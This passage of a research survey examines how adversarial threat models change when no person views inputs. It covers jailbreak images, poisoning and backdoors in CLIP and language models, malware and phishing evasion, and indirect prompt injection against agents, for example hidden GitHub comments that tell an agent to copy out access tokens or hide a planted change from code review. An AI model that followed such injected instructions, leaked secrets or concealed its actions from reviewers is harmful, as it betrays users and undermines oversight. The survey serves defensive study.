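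Both papers tested attacks on small, open models from 2023 with full access to their parameters, so their success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The two situations they describe still occur. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025) describes a single synthetic picture optimised to override a model's safeguards for many different requests, with success rates of up to 93 per cent on certain models. The person who sends this picture with a harmful request wants the answer and has no reason to care how the picture looks.

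Research on outside attackers has moved towards hiding the output as well. The survey *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts* (2024) describes an attack in which a picture makes an honest user's assistant call a software tool chosen by the attacker. The attack balances three aims: a picture that looks unaltered, a reply that still seems useful, and the misuse of the tool. The attacker in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, who may be a rival company, instead wants people to notice the output. Honest people upload the altered pictures to a service, see it reject their harmless requests and lose trust in it.

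In all these outsider attacks, the picture has to look normal because the honest user sees it. If the user's software collects pictures that the user never opens, an outsider has no more need to make them look normal than a malicious user does.

### Training data that few people read

The same trace works for poisoned training data, where the need for stealth changed once people stopped reading it.

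In the simplest kind of poisoning, the attacker adds examples with wrong labels, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". Anyone who checks the data can spot the mismatch. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) avoided this mismatch with clean-label poisoning in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. The attacker alters a picture so that it still looks ordinary and its label is still correct, but a model that trains on it will later misclassify one picture the attacker has chosen. The attacker can leave such pictures on the web and wait for a data-collecting program to pick them up. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) requires the pictures to stay harmful even when an expert labels them correctly. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024) applies the idea to software that interprets speech, and also explains that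 the labels are kept clean because a person curates the data.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, argue that often no person checks the inputs. They studied models such as CLIP, which learn from pictures and captions that programs collect from the internet without human review. They could therefore pair a picture with a plainly false caption. With three such pairs among three million, the model gave the target picture the attacker's label 40 per cent of the time. They also planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. The trigger was a visible checkerboard patch, and with 300 poisoned pictures the backdoor worked about half the time.

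Carlini and Terzis contrast their three poisoned pictures, or 0.0001 per cent of the data, with earlier clean-label attacks that needed about 1 per cent. Dropping stealth probably accounts for only part of that difference, because the earlier attacks targeted other kinds of model and much smaller datasets. The difference is also smaller in absolute numbers, because Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned pictures to make their attack reliable. Programs still screen the data, for example by removing duplicates, but Carlini and Terzis point out that adding a little random noise to the pictures prevents them from being removed as duplicates.

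Even when someone checks the data, the trace has to establish which version they saw. Many large picture datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever trains a model downloads the pictures later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could buy expired web domains on such a list and replace the pictures. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of pictures each. Wikipedia's volunteers undo vandalism within a few minutes on average, but the site makes copies for public download on a predictable schedule, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied. Even after the volunteers correct the page, the false text stays in the copy used as training data. Six of the ten datasets in the study have since adopted a check that reveals whether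 a file has changed.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can backdoor a language model by poisoning very little of its training data. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger ones, and planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

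Anyone who read one of these documents would notice something wrong with it. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then hundreds of randomly chosen word fragments. But a reader was unlikely to come across one, because there was so much training data. The largest model trained on 260 billion word fragments, which is 260 million documents if the average document has 1,000 fragments. Someone who read 10,000 of those documents at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding even one of the 250 that contained the trigger.

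Souly and colleagues require stealth only of the finished model, which must behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. The attacker must hide the backdoor from the people who test the model, since hardly anyone reads the training data. It is less certain that the backdoor would survive the rest of a commercial model's training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from this first stage persist through the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

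## Setting the attacker's limits when nobody looks

If a trace shows that nobody would see an input in time to stop it, the threat model can drop the requirement that the input look normal. The attacker still has other limits. For example, a malware author has to get a file through a mail server, make sure it still does its damage, and gain enough to justify the effort. The threat model can use these limits instead of the perturbation bound ε.

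### The action space as a set

The action space is then the set of inputs that meet three conditions:

**A = { x′ : x′ ∈ D, P(x′) = 1, c(x′) < g(x′) }**

1. The attacker can deliver x′ through the channel. D is the set of inputs that can reach the model. An upload form may refuse very large files, and a camera can only record things that someone can physically put in front of it.
2. The payload works. P(x′) is 1 if the input still does what the attacker needs, and 0 if it doesn't.
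3. The attack costs less than success is worth. c(x′) is the cost of making and submitting the input, and g(x′) is what the attacker gains if it succeeds.

Nothing in this definition refers to an original input, or to how x′ looks.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) give a similar list in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, a paper on Android malware. They ask anyone designing an attack to state which changes the attacker can make, what behaviour the input must keep, what processing it must survive (such as image compression or the removal of unused code), and how it stays plausible to a person who inspects it. Only plausibility depends on a human viewer, so the other limits still apply in an unattended pipeline. An attacker can still succeed within these limits. In experiments using a collection of about 170,000 apps, they automatically altered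 malicious apps to get past a well-known detector and a hardened version of it, usually within minutes per app.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) limits the attacker mainly by the price of the attack. One example is a fraud detector that sees the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. There is no clear way to judge whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is "imperceptible", and a fraudster has no reason to care. But the fraudster has to get an iPhone to make the switch, and earns more from a $2,000 transaction than from a $200 one.

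Kireev and colleagues call the gain minus the cost the utility of an attack, and assume that the attacker goes ahead only if the utility reaches some margin τ (tau). If all versions of an input would earn the same amount, this gives each input x its own budget:

**ε(x) = g(x) − τ**

Suppose that switching phones costs $300 and the fraudster wants at least $50 of profit. The fraudster can then spend up to $150 on a $200 transaction, which is too little to switch phones, and up to $1,950 on a $2,000 transaction, which is enough. Any single budget for both transactions gets one of them wrong. In their experiments, defences that treated every input as equally valuable could weaken protection against attackers who care about profit.

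Defenders rarely know what an attack costs, but Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound is enough, because a system that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. However, a very low estimate puts nearly every input in the attacker's action space, and the defender may waste effort protecting against attacks that nobody would attempt.

The same comparison should include the chance of failure, since an attack that works half the time is worth about half as much. It should also include the chance of detection, which Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting from the gain as an expected loss, as in the earlier example of the attacker who risked a $10,000 account. A threat model can therefore count the risk of being detected by an observer as part of an attack's cost, and doesn't need a separate rule about stealth.

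### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues describe five action spaces, which the table lists roughly from tightest to loosest. The last column shows what the argument so far implies for a system whose inputs nobody sees before it acts.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example | With no viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found in 2018 | No longer applies |
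| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match | Applies if the attacker needs an audience later |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A disguise at a guarded gate | No longer applies |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the payload | Malware | Applies |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition | Applies |

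The pirated match stays on the list because its audience arrives after the copyright filter has made its decision.

A pirate has to stream one particular match, but someone who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a social network can try different pictures until the filter misses one. They may not need to alter any of them. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "test set attack" for submitting ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake. If a filter misses 1 per cent of banned pictures and someone uploads a hundred of them, on average one will get through.

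A phone thief has even fewer constraints and can hold up anything the camera will register. The thief doesn't have to preserve any content, but the attack still has to work in the physical world.

A defence that holds against a tightly limited attacker can fail completely when the limits are loosened. Gilmer and colleagues tested the digit classifier trained by Mądry's group, which had survived many attacks within an L∞ limit of 0.3. When they changed the background pixels freely but left each digit readable, the classifier got every picture wrong. They also tried drawing a line across the picture at a random angle. This attack needed no knowledge of the model and took a median of six tries to find an error.

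### Searching for the smallest change or the surest error

Once a threat model has an action space, a tester still has to decide what to look for in it. A minimum-distance attack solves this problem:

**minimise d(x, x′) over all x′ for which f(x′) ≠ f(x)**

Here f(x) is the model's answer for the original input x, and d is the chosen distance. A maximum-confidence attack solves a different one:

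**maximise s_wrong(x′) − s_right(x′) over all x′ in A**

In this formula, s_right is the model's score for the right answer and s_wrong is its highest score for any other answer. Their difference is the margin by which the model is wrong. In Biggio and Roli's version, A contains every input that is within a maximum distance of the original and has all its values in their valid range. The same search works with the three-part action space, but it is harder when the attacker can't adjust each value freely.

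Suppose a malware scanner gives a file a score of 4.0 and passes any file that scores below 0. Each harmless text string the attacker adds to the file lowers the score by 0.5. The minimum-distance attack adds nine strings and stops at −0.5, since eight would only bring the score to 0. An attacker with room for forty strings can lower the score to 4.0 − 40 × 0.5 = −16.

The extra strings matter when the scanner changes, as it does with each retraining, or when the attacker has been testing against an imperfect copy of it.

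| Change to the scanner | Score with nine strings | Score with forty strings |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5, passes | −16, passes |
| The file's starting score rises by 1 | 0.5, caught | −15, passes |
| Each string counts half as much | 1.75, caught | −6, passes |
| The scanner ignores the strings | 4.0, caught | 4.0, caught |

A large margin survives moderate changes, but it doesn't help once the scanner stops using the feature that the attacker relies on.

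Adding forty strings makes sense only if each one takes almost no effort. If each took a day's work, the attacker would add fewer, probably just enough for a comfortable margin. Pierazzi and colleagues allow for this by counting an attack as a success only if its margin exceeds a chosen confidence κ (kappa). With κ set to 5, the attacker in the example needs 19 strings.

The minimum-distance problem is still useful if d measures the attacker's cost. Its solution is then the cheapest successful attack, and if that attack costs more than success is worth to the attacker, no sensible attacker will try.

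### What counts as an error

Under the standard rule, an altered input keeps the original's label because the change is too small to matter. If an attacker can change the whole input or create one from scratch, this reasoning no longer applies, and the correct label has to be determined another way.

For many unattended systems, the correct decision can depend on a fact that has nothing to do with how the input looks, such as whether a program steals passwords or whether the account holder authorised a payment. Someone holding a stolen phone is not its owner, whatever they show to the camera. The system makes an error when its decision conflicts with the fact.

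This makes the payload condition part of the definition of an error. If an attacker changes a malicious program so much that it no longer does any harm, a scanner is right to pass it, but an evaluation that never runs the altered program will count that decision as a failure. Running the programs doesn't settle every case, since no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. Pierazzi and colleagues instead treat two programs as equivalent if they pass the same set of automated tests, which can miss differences the tests don't cover.

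Loose action spaces better suit systems that have a right answer for every possible input, such as a face lock, which should refuse anything other than its owner. A classifier that must name the animal in a picture has no right answer for coloured noise. Before testing it on unconstrained inputs, the classifier's owner has to decide what it should do with them, for example decline to answer.

In other systems, the correct output depends on how people understand the input, such as whether readers would take a post as a threat. A test of a moderation system therefore needs human readers, even if no one reviews posts when the system runs.

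Three recent studies set the limit by the payload, the price or the reader, and none requires the attack to be invisible.

### Malware that still has to work

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked part of the system that checks Gmail attachments. Thorough scanning is slow, so a small neural network called Magika first identifies each file's type and sends the file to a specialist scanner, such as one for PDFs. If Magika gets the type wrong, the file may go to a scanner that isn't equipped to recognise it.

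Nasr and colleagues limit the attacker by requiring that the altered file keep its format and still do its damage. They reject both usual reasons for counting changes, because nobody looks at the bytes and "humans are not the judge of whether or not a file is malicious". They still count changed bytes to measure how hard the attack is and to compare defences.

The researchers eventually fooled Magika every time on seven common file types, and changing 13 bytes was enough in 90 per cent of cases. They could work from the model's exact parameters because Google had published it. With Gmail's permission, they also emailed an altered malicious PDF to their own account, and it arrived, but they had to get past other checks too, including rules about file names. Most of their results measure only whether Magika misidentified a file, which is one step towards delivering malware.

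Keeping the parameters secret gave only limited protection. In a test that ignored file formats, changing ten bytes fooled the published model about 90 per cent of the time. When the attacker had to practise on a similar model trained from scratch, the figure fell to 35 per cent, but rose when the attacker practised on several models at once. The researchers therefore added a step that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. Against the new version, an attacker with 512 practice models had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 per cent of the time. Google has deployed this defence in Gmail.

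That is a real improvement, but an attacker isn't limited to 50 bytes. Nasr and colleagues estimate that in most common binary formats, an attacker can change more than 1,000 bytes near the start of the file without affecting what the file does. They also report that changing many bytes, even at random, can still make the defended model fail. Since nobody will notice whether a file has 50 altered bytes or 1,000, a threat model for this system should use the larger figure.

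### Phishing pages and the price of each edit

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) limits the attacker by the cost of changing a website's features. It uses a public dataset of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features with values of suspicious, neutral or legitimate. The attacker pays to move features towards "legitimate" until the phishing classifier accepts the site.

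Each change is measured in units of time and effort. A change that the operator of a phishing site can make within a day, such as editing the page itself, counts as one unit. A change that takes weeks, such as building up web traffic, counts as four. Allagan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the median phishing campaign lasts less than 21 hours, so most attackers don't have time for the slower changes.

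They trained four kinds of classifier, with accuracies between 93 and 97 per cent, and calculated the lowest-cost evasion for 300 phishing sites that all four had caught. The median cost was two units for every classifier, and more than 80 per cent of the edits were to three low-cost features.

A simple proof in the paper shows why a better model didn't help. If at least half of the detected sites can pass with a single edit that costs one unit, the median cost of evasion can't exceed one unit, whatever model the defender uses. The defender has to remove the features that are easy to change or make them harder to change.

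Doing this only in part achieves little. When the researchers kept eight features, most of them slow to change, and made it impossible to fake the slow ones completely, between 17 and 19 per cent of sites could no longer evade the three more complex classifiers. The other sites still evaded them at a median cost of two units, because one low-cost feature remained. The simplest classifier stopped none of the sites.

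The figure of two units depends on the assumed prices, and doubling the price of the cheap edits raised it to four. The dataset is also old and lacks many of the signals that detectors now use. A more basic weakness is that the researchers edited rows of feature values without building the corresponding websites, so they have not shown that each row could be a working page that still deceives people. The study tests the cost condition well but assumes that the payload condition holds.

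### Harmful messages that people can still read

Someone who posts abuse online wants people to read it. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who place a harmful message inside harmless text and use spacing, emphasis and layout to draw the reader's eye to it. Many moderation systems process only the sequence of characters and lose most of these visual cues. The attacker's limit is almost the opposite of imperceptibility, because the attack fails if people don't notice the message.

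Yang and colleagues measured this limit before testing any evasion. In two rounds of user studies, they narrowed 108 styles to ten, each of which let at least 80 per cent of participants identify the hidden message. They then tested the messages on 13 moderation systems, including commercial services and open models.

With one attempt per message, the attack used a style that 92 per cent of participants could read. The ten systems for which the paper gives separate results had caught 45 to 100 per cent of the original messages, depending on the system and the kind of harm, but caught at most 17 per cent of the restyled ones. With up to three attempts, the detection rate fell below 1 per cent, while more than 86 per cent of participants could still recognise the messages. Older attacks, which alter individual characters or words, evaded the same systems 5 to 63 per cent of the time.

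These results probably overstate how many people would be exposed to the messages. Participants had to identify a message, and someone scrolling through comments may not look as carefully. The language models in the test, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, are also well behind current models. Even so, a test that allowed only small or unnoticeable changes to the text would have missed this attack, because the attacker's changes are meant to be noticed.

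### What real attackers do

Researchers carried out all three of these attacks. Evidence about whether criminals use such attacks is harder to find. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

Apruzzese and colleagues' best evidence is the set of 100 evasive phishing pages described earlier, which used tricks such as blurred logos and altered company names. Phishers have used such tricks for decades to stop software from reading the text in pictures. The researchers can't rule out that someone designed a few of the pages with gradients, the method behind most attacks in research, and they note that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. But simple tricks often work, and an attacker who can evade detection with a blurred logo has little reason to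 try anything more elaborate.

They also studied a 2021 contest that resembled a real attack in some ways. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had 42 days to get them past seven detectors. They could rewrite a page's code as long as the page looked the same in a browser, and they could submit pages to the detectors and see the scores. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organisers ranked them by how many queries they had made.

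| Place | Queries | What is known of the method |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Expert knowledge of web pages |
| Second | 343 | Unpublished |
| Third | 608 | Expert knowledge of web pages |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Probably automated |

According to slides by Apruzzese and colleagues, the teams in first and third place relied only on their expertise. The winners had planned to build a copy of the detectors and attack the copy. That approach takes many queries, and they dropped it when they saw how few the team then in the lead had used.

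The number of queries was a poor measure of how much work an attack took. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12, while the two winners finished on the last day. The winners spent some time waiting to see how their rivals did, so the gap in work was smaller than the gap in finishing dates. Still, a criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed method, or the fourth, which used by far the most queries but probably took little human effort.

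Researchers seldom measure this kind of cost. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences and found that only three gave a cost in money and none counted people's time. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that calculating an adversarial input is cheap for a criminal and that the expensive part is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious trace.

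An attacker pays for such a tool once. If it costs $50,000 to build and produces 100,000 files, it adds 50 cents to the cost of each. An attack that would lose money on a single file can therefore be profitable over a large campaign, so a threat model should compare costs and gains for the whole campaign.

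## Hidden and visible instructions aimed at language-model agents

Restyled abuse gets past moderation software because readers can see spacing and emphasis that the software discards. An attacker can also do the reverse and give software text that readers never see. Hidden text is especially useful against language models because they can follow instructions written in ordinary language.

A language-model agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as booking a hotel or sorting bug reports. It reads web pages, emails and files along the way. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in that material for the model to follow. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that this can work because the software combines its developer's instructions with outside text in a single input and has no reliable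 way to keep the two apart. The attacker doesn't need to contact the model directly, because an honest user asks the agent to read the page.

### What people see and what software receives

A web server's reply contains more than the page a visitor sees. It begins with headers, short lines of technical information that the browser uses but doesn't display. The page's source code follows, and may include programmers' comments, descriptions for search engines, and text that the page's styling makes invisible. An agent may work from a screenshot, the extracted text, the source code or the server's whole reply. The rendering gap is the difference between what a file or page shows a person and what software extracts from it.

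Someone can hide text within the visible page, for example by making it white on a white background or shrinking it to one pixel, or put it somewhere that people never look, such as a header. Studies often count both as hidden, but a person who writes in white on white has deliberately tried to stop viewers from reading the text, so they probably had a human viewer in mind. Using a header doesn't imply any wish for secrecy, because headers are an ordinary place to leave a message for a program.

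McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, distinguishes an instruction's carrier, the ordinary-looking content around it, from its concealment. If a résumé contains an instruction in white text, the résumé is the carrier and the white colour is the concealment. McHugh also notes that attackers may want to conceal an instruction from something other than a person. Misspelling or encoding it can get it past a filter that searches for suspicious phrases, and rewording it can make the model less likely to refuse. An unreadable instruction therefore doesn't prove that the attacker was trying to hide it from people.

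### Instructions found on the web

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about the subject. This left 12,075 confirmed instances, or about ten per million addresses. Targeted searches of Censys and Shodan, two catalogues of internet-connected servers, added 3,312 more, for a total of 15,387.

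| Where the instruction was | Instances | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| In a channel that browsers never display | 10,779 | 70.1% |
| In a page element, but invisible on the screen | 2,703 | 17.6% |
| In a page element, and visible | 236 | 1.5% |
| In a page element that had gone or would not load | 1,669 | 10.8% |

About 87 per cent of the instances were therefore invisible to visitors. Of the 4,608 in page elements, the researchers confirmed only 5.1 per cent as visible, but more than a third were gone or did not load when they checked in January 2026. Of those they could still examine, 8 per cent were visible. Even if all those they could not check had been visible, the visible share of all instances would have been only about 12 per cent.

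The test for invisibility was broad, however. It counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that web accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Many people can read text slightly below that level, so some of the "invisible" text may only have been faint.

Site operators were responsible for 78 per cent of the instances, and many were defending their own content. The largest group, with 8,894 instances, was meant to disrupt whatever the AI system was doing, mostly by making it produce rubbish such as random numbers. In 4,093 instances the text was meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal data or copyrighted material, in 3,096 to make bots reveal themselves, and in only 13 to steal information. Some instances had more than one aim.

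To test whether such instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of the pages to 13 models and asked for a summary. Each model received every page in four formats.

| Format | What the model receives | Followed the instruction | Produced an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The text without the page's code | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | The source code, including comments and styling | 1.1% | 20.3% |
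| Snapshot | A structured description of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | The source code and the headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models followed the instruction in 4.2 per cent of all tests, and in 8.0 per cent of those with plain text. The overall rate was 1.2 per cent for large models and 0.6 per cent for both medium-sized models and commercial models of undisclosed size. The researchers suggest that source code contains signs that an instruction is hidden, whereas in plain text the instruction looks like the rest of the page. Length probably explains part of the difference, since source code was often too long for a model to process.

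About half of these instructions on the web are in headers. Of the four formats, only the raw response includes headers, and models hardly ever followed instructions in it. Hiding an instruction where people will never find it may therefore also hide it from the agent. These results all come from a summarising task, and an agent that can send emails or make payments might be easier or harder to mislead.

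### Hidden text on GitHub

On GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, anyone with an account can open an "issue" to report a problem. Many projects now use agents to sort new issues, so outsiders can write text that a project's agent will read. An issue can include HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display but which an agent reading the raw text receives in full.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, examined 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments, two-thirds of them from June to September 2026. About 4.9 million contained hidden text. Language models screened these, and the researchers reviewed the rest by hand, confirming 2,281 items with hidden text addressed to AI systems, or 16 per million items examined.

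| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims a task so that other agents leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 | A form tells agents not to edit the section meant for a person |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | A bug report tries to obtain a project's access keys |

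Attacks were rare, at about one in 3.3 million items. Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or outputs. Nineteen of the 43 tried to steal secrets, eight tried to forge the agent's decision, and the other 16 tried to use the agent for the attacker's benefit, for example to promote the attacker's projects.

In one of the thefts, maintainers of Google's Gemini CLI project saw what looked like an ordinary report about a program that crashed on start-up. It also contained a hidden comment with instructions for the project's agent to copy out an access token.

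Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 attacks on five models, giving each model simulated tools and the role of the agent under attack. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, at least partly carried out eight attacks (19 per cent), and the other four models carried out none. Small, fast models are a natural choice for an agent that has to read every new issue. When the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model did what the attacker wanted. They recorded only one response to each attack, so they could not see how a longer exchange would have developed.

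### Why hide from someone who may not be there?

People may hide text even where hardly anyone looks, partly because hiding it takes almost no effort. Turning text into an HTML comment takes seven extra characters and no styling. If that effort is worth a cent, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of losing a $10,000 account is enough to justify it. Hidden text is therefore weak evidence that whoever hid it expected a viewer.

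Many writers also hide instructions to keep the visible text tidy, a reason unrelated to detection. Site owners don't want to clutter their pages with messages for bots. GitHub projects put guidance in the comments of their issue forms so that it stays out of the finished report. These writers would lose little if a visitor found the text. Tidiness probably explains most of the hidden defensive text on the web and much of the hidden harmless text on GitHub.

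Attackers on GitHub have a reason to hide their instructions from people, because maintainers read the same issues. They typically place the hidden instruction after a believable visible report, which would be unnecessary if no person ever looked. But agents that sort issues often read each one as soon as someone posts it, probably before any maintainer does. If the attack succeeds at once, hiding the instruction can only delay the response, which could give the attacker more time to use a stolen key.

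Stealth is more useful when an attack has to stay online until an agent encounters it. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact. Maintainers had closed some of the issues, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text, and only one of the projects had removed an attack.

Some attackers also need to hide what the agent does. In one case, an attacker used hidden text in a feature request to ask a coding agent to give one user of a game bot a secret advantage. The attacker also asked the agent to conceal this during code review, so they clearly expected someone to read the code.

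Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that pushed fake websites up search results so that agents would find them. One site posed as software documentation and the other as a cryptocurrency service. The attackers used styling to hide the instructions from human visitors, perhaps because people could also find the sites and report them.

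The available counts cannot show how much each reason matters. Nakibly and Babo searched only for hidden text, so they could not measure what share of the injections on GitHub are hidden. Khodayari and colleagues could find visible instructions, but only those containing a known phrase. An attacker who leaves an instruction visible has good reason to make it sound like ordinary text, which their search would miss.

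Many of the web instances are also copies. A single wording appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts in the study, which may reflect one operator or one popular example. The 15,387 instances therefore come from far fewer separate decisions to hide text.

Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, collected injections from live web pages, including one meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. According to a summary by the cybersecurity company HEAL Security, the most common method was visible text in a page footer, at 37.8 per cent of cases, compared with 1.5 per cent in the larger web study. The two teams collected their cases in different ways, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the web as a whole.

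### Attacks in plain sight

In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) test instructions that the attacker makes no attempt to hide, placing them in pop-ups, chat messages and emails. They accept that people would usually notice them, but assume that the user has handed over a task and is not watching. Their attacker can post content where an agent is likely to go, but doesn't know what the user asked for or how the agent works.

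The 306 test cases use imitations of five services, including Amazon and Booking.com. Agents that could control a whole computer completed the attacker's task in up to 51 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the service. Agents confined to a web browser did so in up to 100 per cent. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

The effect of the user's request may be more lasting. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97 per cent of cases when the user asked it to reply to emails, but in only 17 per cent when the user asked for a summary. Cao and colleagues suggest that an instruction to send a message is more plausible when the agent is already writing replies. Even when no person is watching, an attack may work better if it fits the agent's task.

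Cao and colleagues list the absence of a user as a limitation, because in practice someone might see the message and intervene. They recommend research on instructions that agents can see in a screenshot but people cannot.

In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) make stealth a goal of the attack. Their attacker is an advertiser or merchant who controls one picture, about 300 pixels square, on an otherwise trustworthy site. The attacker cannot change the site's buttons or code, but has full access to the open model the agent uses. The attacker alters the picture with an image generator and small pixel changes until the agent takes the action the attacker wants, such as clicking a button in the advertisement.

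In tests on 163 tasks, agents stated the attacker's action as their next step in 95 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Most of the agents also had to match that action to a button or menu on the page, and here the attack succeeded in 70 to 97 per cent of cases. The tests used saved screenshots, so they don't show what would happen over a whole shopping trip.

With one model, limiting the pixel changes to the darkest parts of the picture, where people are less likely to notice them, reduced the attack's success rate only from 97.4 to 95.7 per cent. But each picture took about an hour to make and required the model's parameters. Written instructions in the same space required neither that time nor the parameters, but they made the agent state the attacker's action in only 16 to 36 per cent of cases with the same four models, depending on the wording and the model.

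It is less clear who the picture has to fool. Dai and colleagues say that people would recognise a pop-up as abnormal, but their threat model doesn't include a user who watches the agent. However, the site's staff may check an advertisement before it appears, and ordinary shoppers can complain about it. These viewers are a better reason for stealth than a user who has left the agent to work alone.

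There is little evidence that these viewers would miss the attack. Dai and colleagues showed 30 people ten pairs of screenshots each, with their own stealthy attack in one and a different attack in the other, and asked which looked malicious. People chose the stealthy attack 22 times out of 300. It therefore looked less suspicious than the alternatives, some of which used obvious text or pop-ups, but this doesn't show that someone would accept the altered picture if they saw it alone.

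Whether to test an agent with hidden or visible instructions depends on where it works. If it shops while its user sleeps, visible instructions are the more relevant test, unless the site checks what its sellers post.

### Decisions about text that anyone could read

Companies also use "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers. These models can send a complaint to the right department or judge whether a password found in public code is real. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can add text to the end of one field, such as a complaint that the attacker wrote. The original text, the question and the list of answers stay the same. The attacker can query the model repeatedly and see the probability it gives each answer.

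In a test of seven models on 240 records, the attacker tried to force every possible wrong answer. When a model had first judged a record correctly, the attack produced the chosen wrong answer in 31.6 to 99.4 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. Successful attacks took a median of 17 to 72 queries and cost about two cents or less. The most vulnerable model had judged only 65 per cent of the records correctly before the attack, but OpenAI's gpt-6-luna had judged 95 per cent correctly and still gave the attacker's answer in 88 per cent of attempts.

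The added text is visible and often states the answer the attacker wants, so Birur and colleagues say the threat applies to decisions made without review. In a simpler version of the attack, disguising the text by encoding it as a string of letters and digits made it less effective than plain text on every model, with success rates between 0.6 and 8.8 per cent. Adding a false claim that someone had already decided the case worked much better than using a command alone. On gpt-6-luna, it raised success from 1.2 to 68.2 per cent.

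As with the phishing detector described earlier, some companies have a person review only the decisions the model is unsure about. If every decision below 85 per cent confidence went to a reviewer, who could read the added text, this would have caught most of the answers the attacker forced from four of the models. On two others, the attacker could replace about one in five confident decisions with a wrong answer that was also above the threshold, and on the last model nearly nine in ten.

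Even failed attacks pushed between 66 and 91 per cent of the confident decisions below the threshold, so an attacker could overload the reviewers without causing any wrong answers.

These tests may underestimate how many wrong answers could avoid review, because the search stopped soon after the model chose the wrong answer instead of continuing to raise the model's confidence in it.

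## Whether human reviewers notice visible changes

In the attacks on decision models, anyone who read an altered complaint would have seen the added claim that someone had already decided the case. Many systems have people who could notice such visible changes. Moderators check some posts before they appear, guards stand at gates, and users watch agents work and can stop them. If these people reliably catch visible attacks, attackers have to be subtle, and a threat model that drops the limit on visible changes is too pessimistic.

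### Four steps to a stopped attack

A reviewer prevents harm only if four things happen:

1. The change is visible in the version the reviewer sees. Fine detail can vanish in a thumbnail, and hidden text doesn't appear on the page at all.
2. The reviewer notices it.
3. The reviewer takes it as a sign of an attack, when it could also be a typing error, a bad camera or somebody's odd taste.
4. The reviewer can still stop the action, and does.

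If the rate for each step counts only the attacks that got as far as that step, the chance of stopping an attack is the product of the four:

**P(stopped) = P(visible) × P(noticed) × P(judged suspicious) × P(stopped in time)**

The rates in this table are invented, but they show how quickly the product falls.

| Reviewer | Visible | Noticed | Judged suspicious | Stopped in time | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
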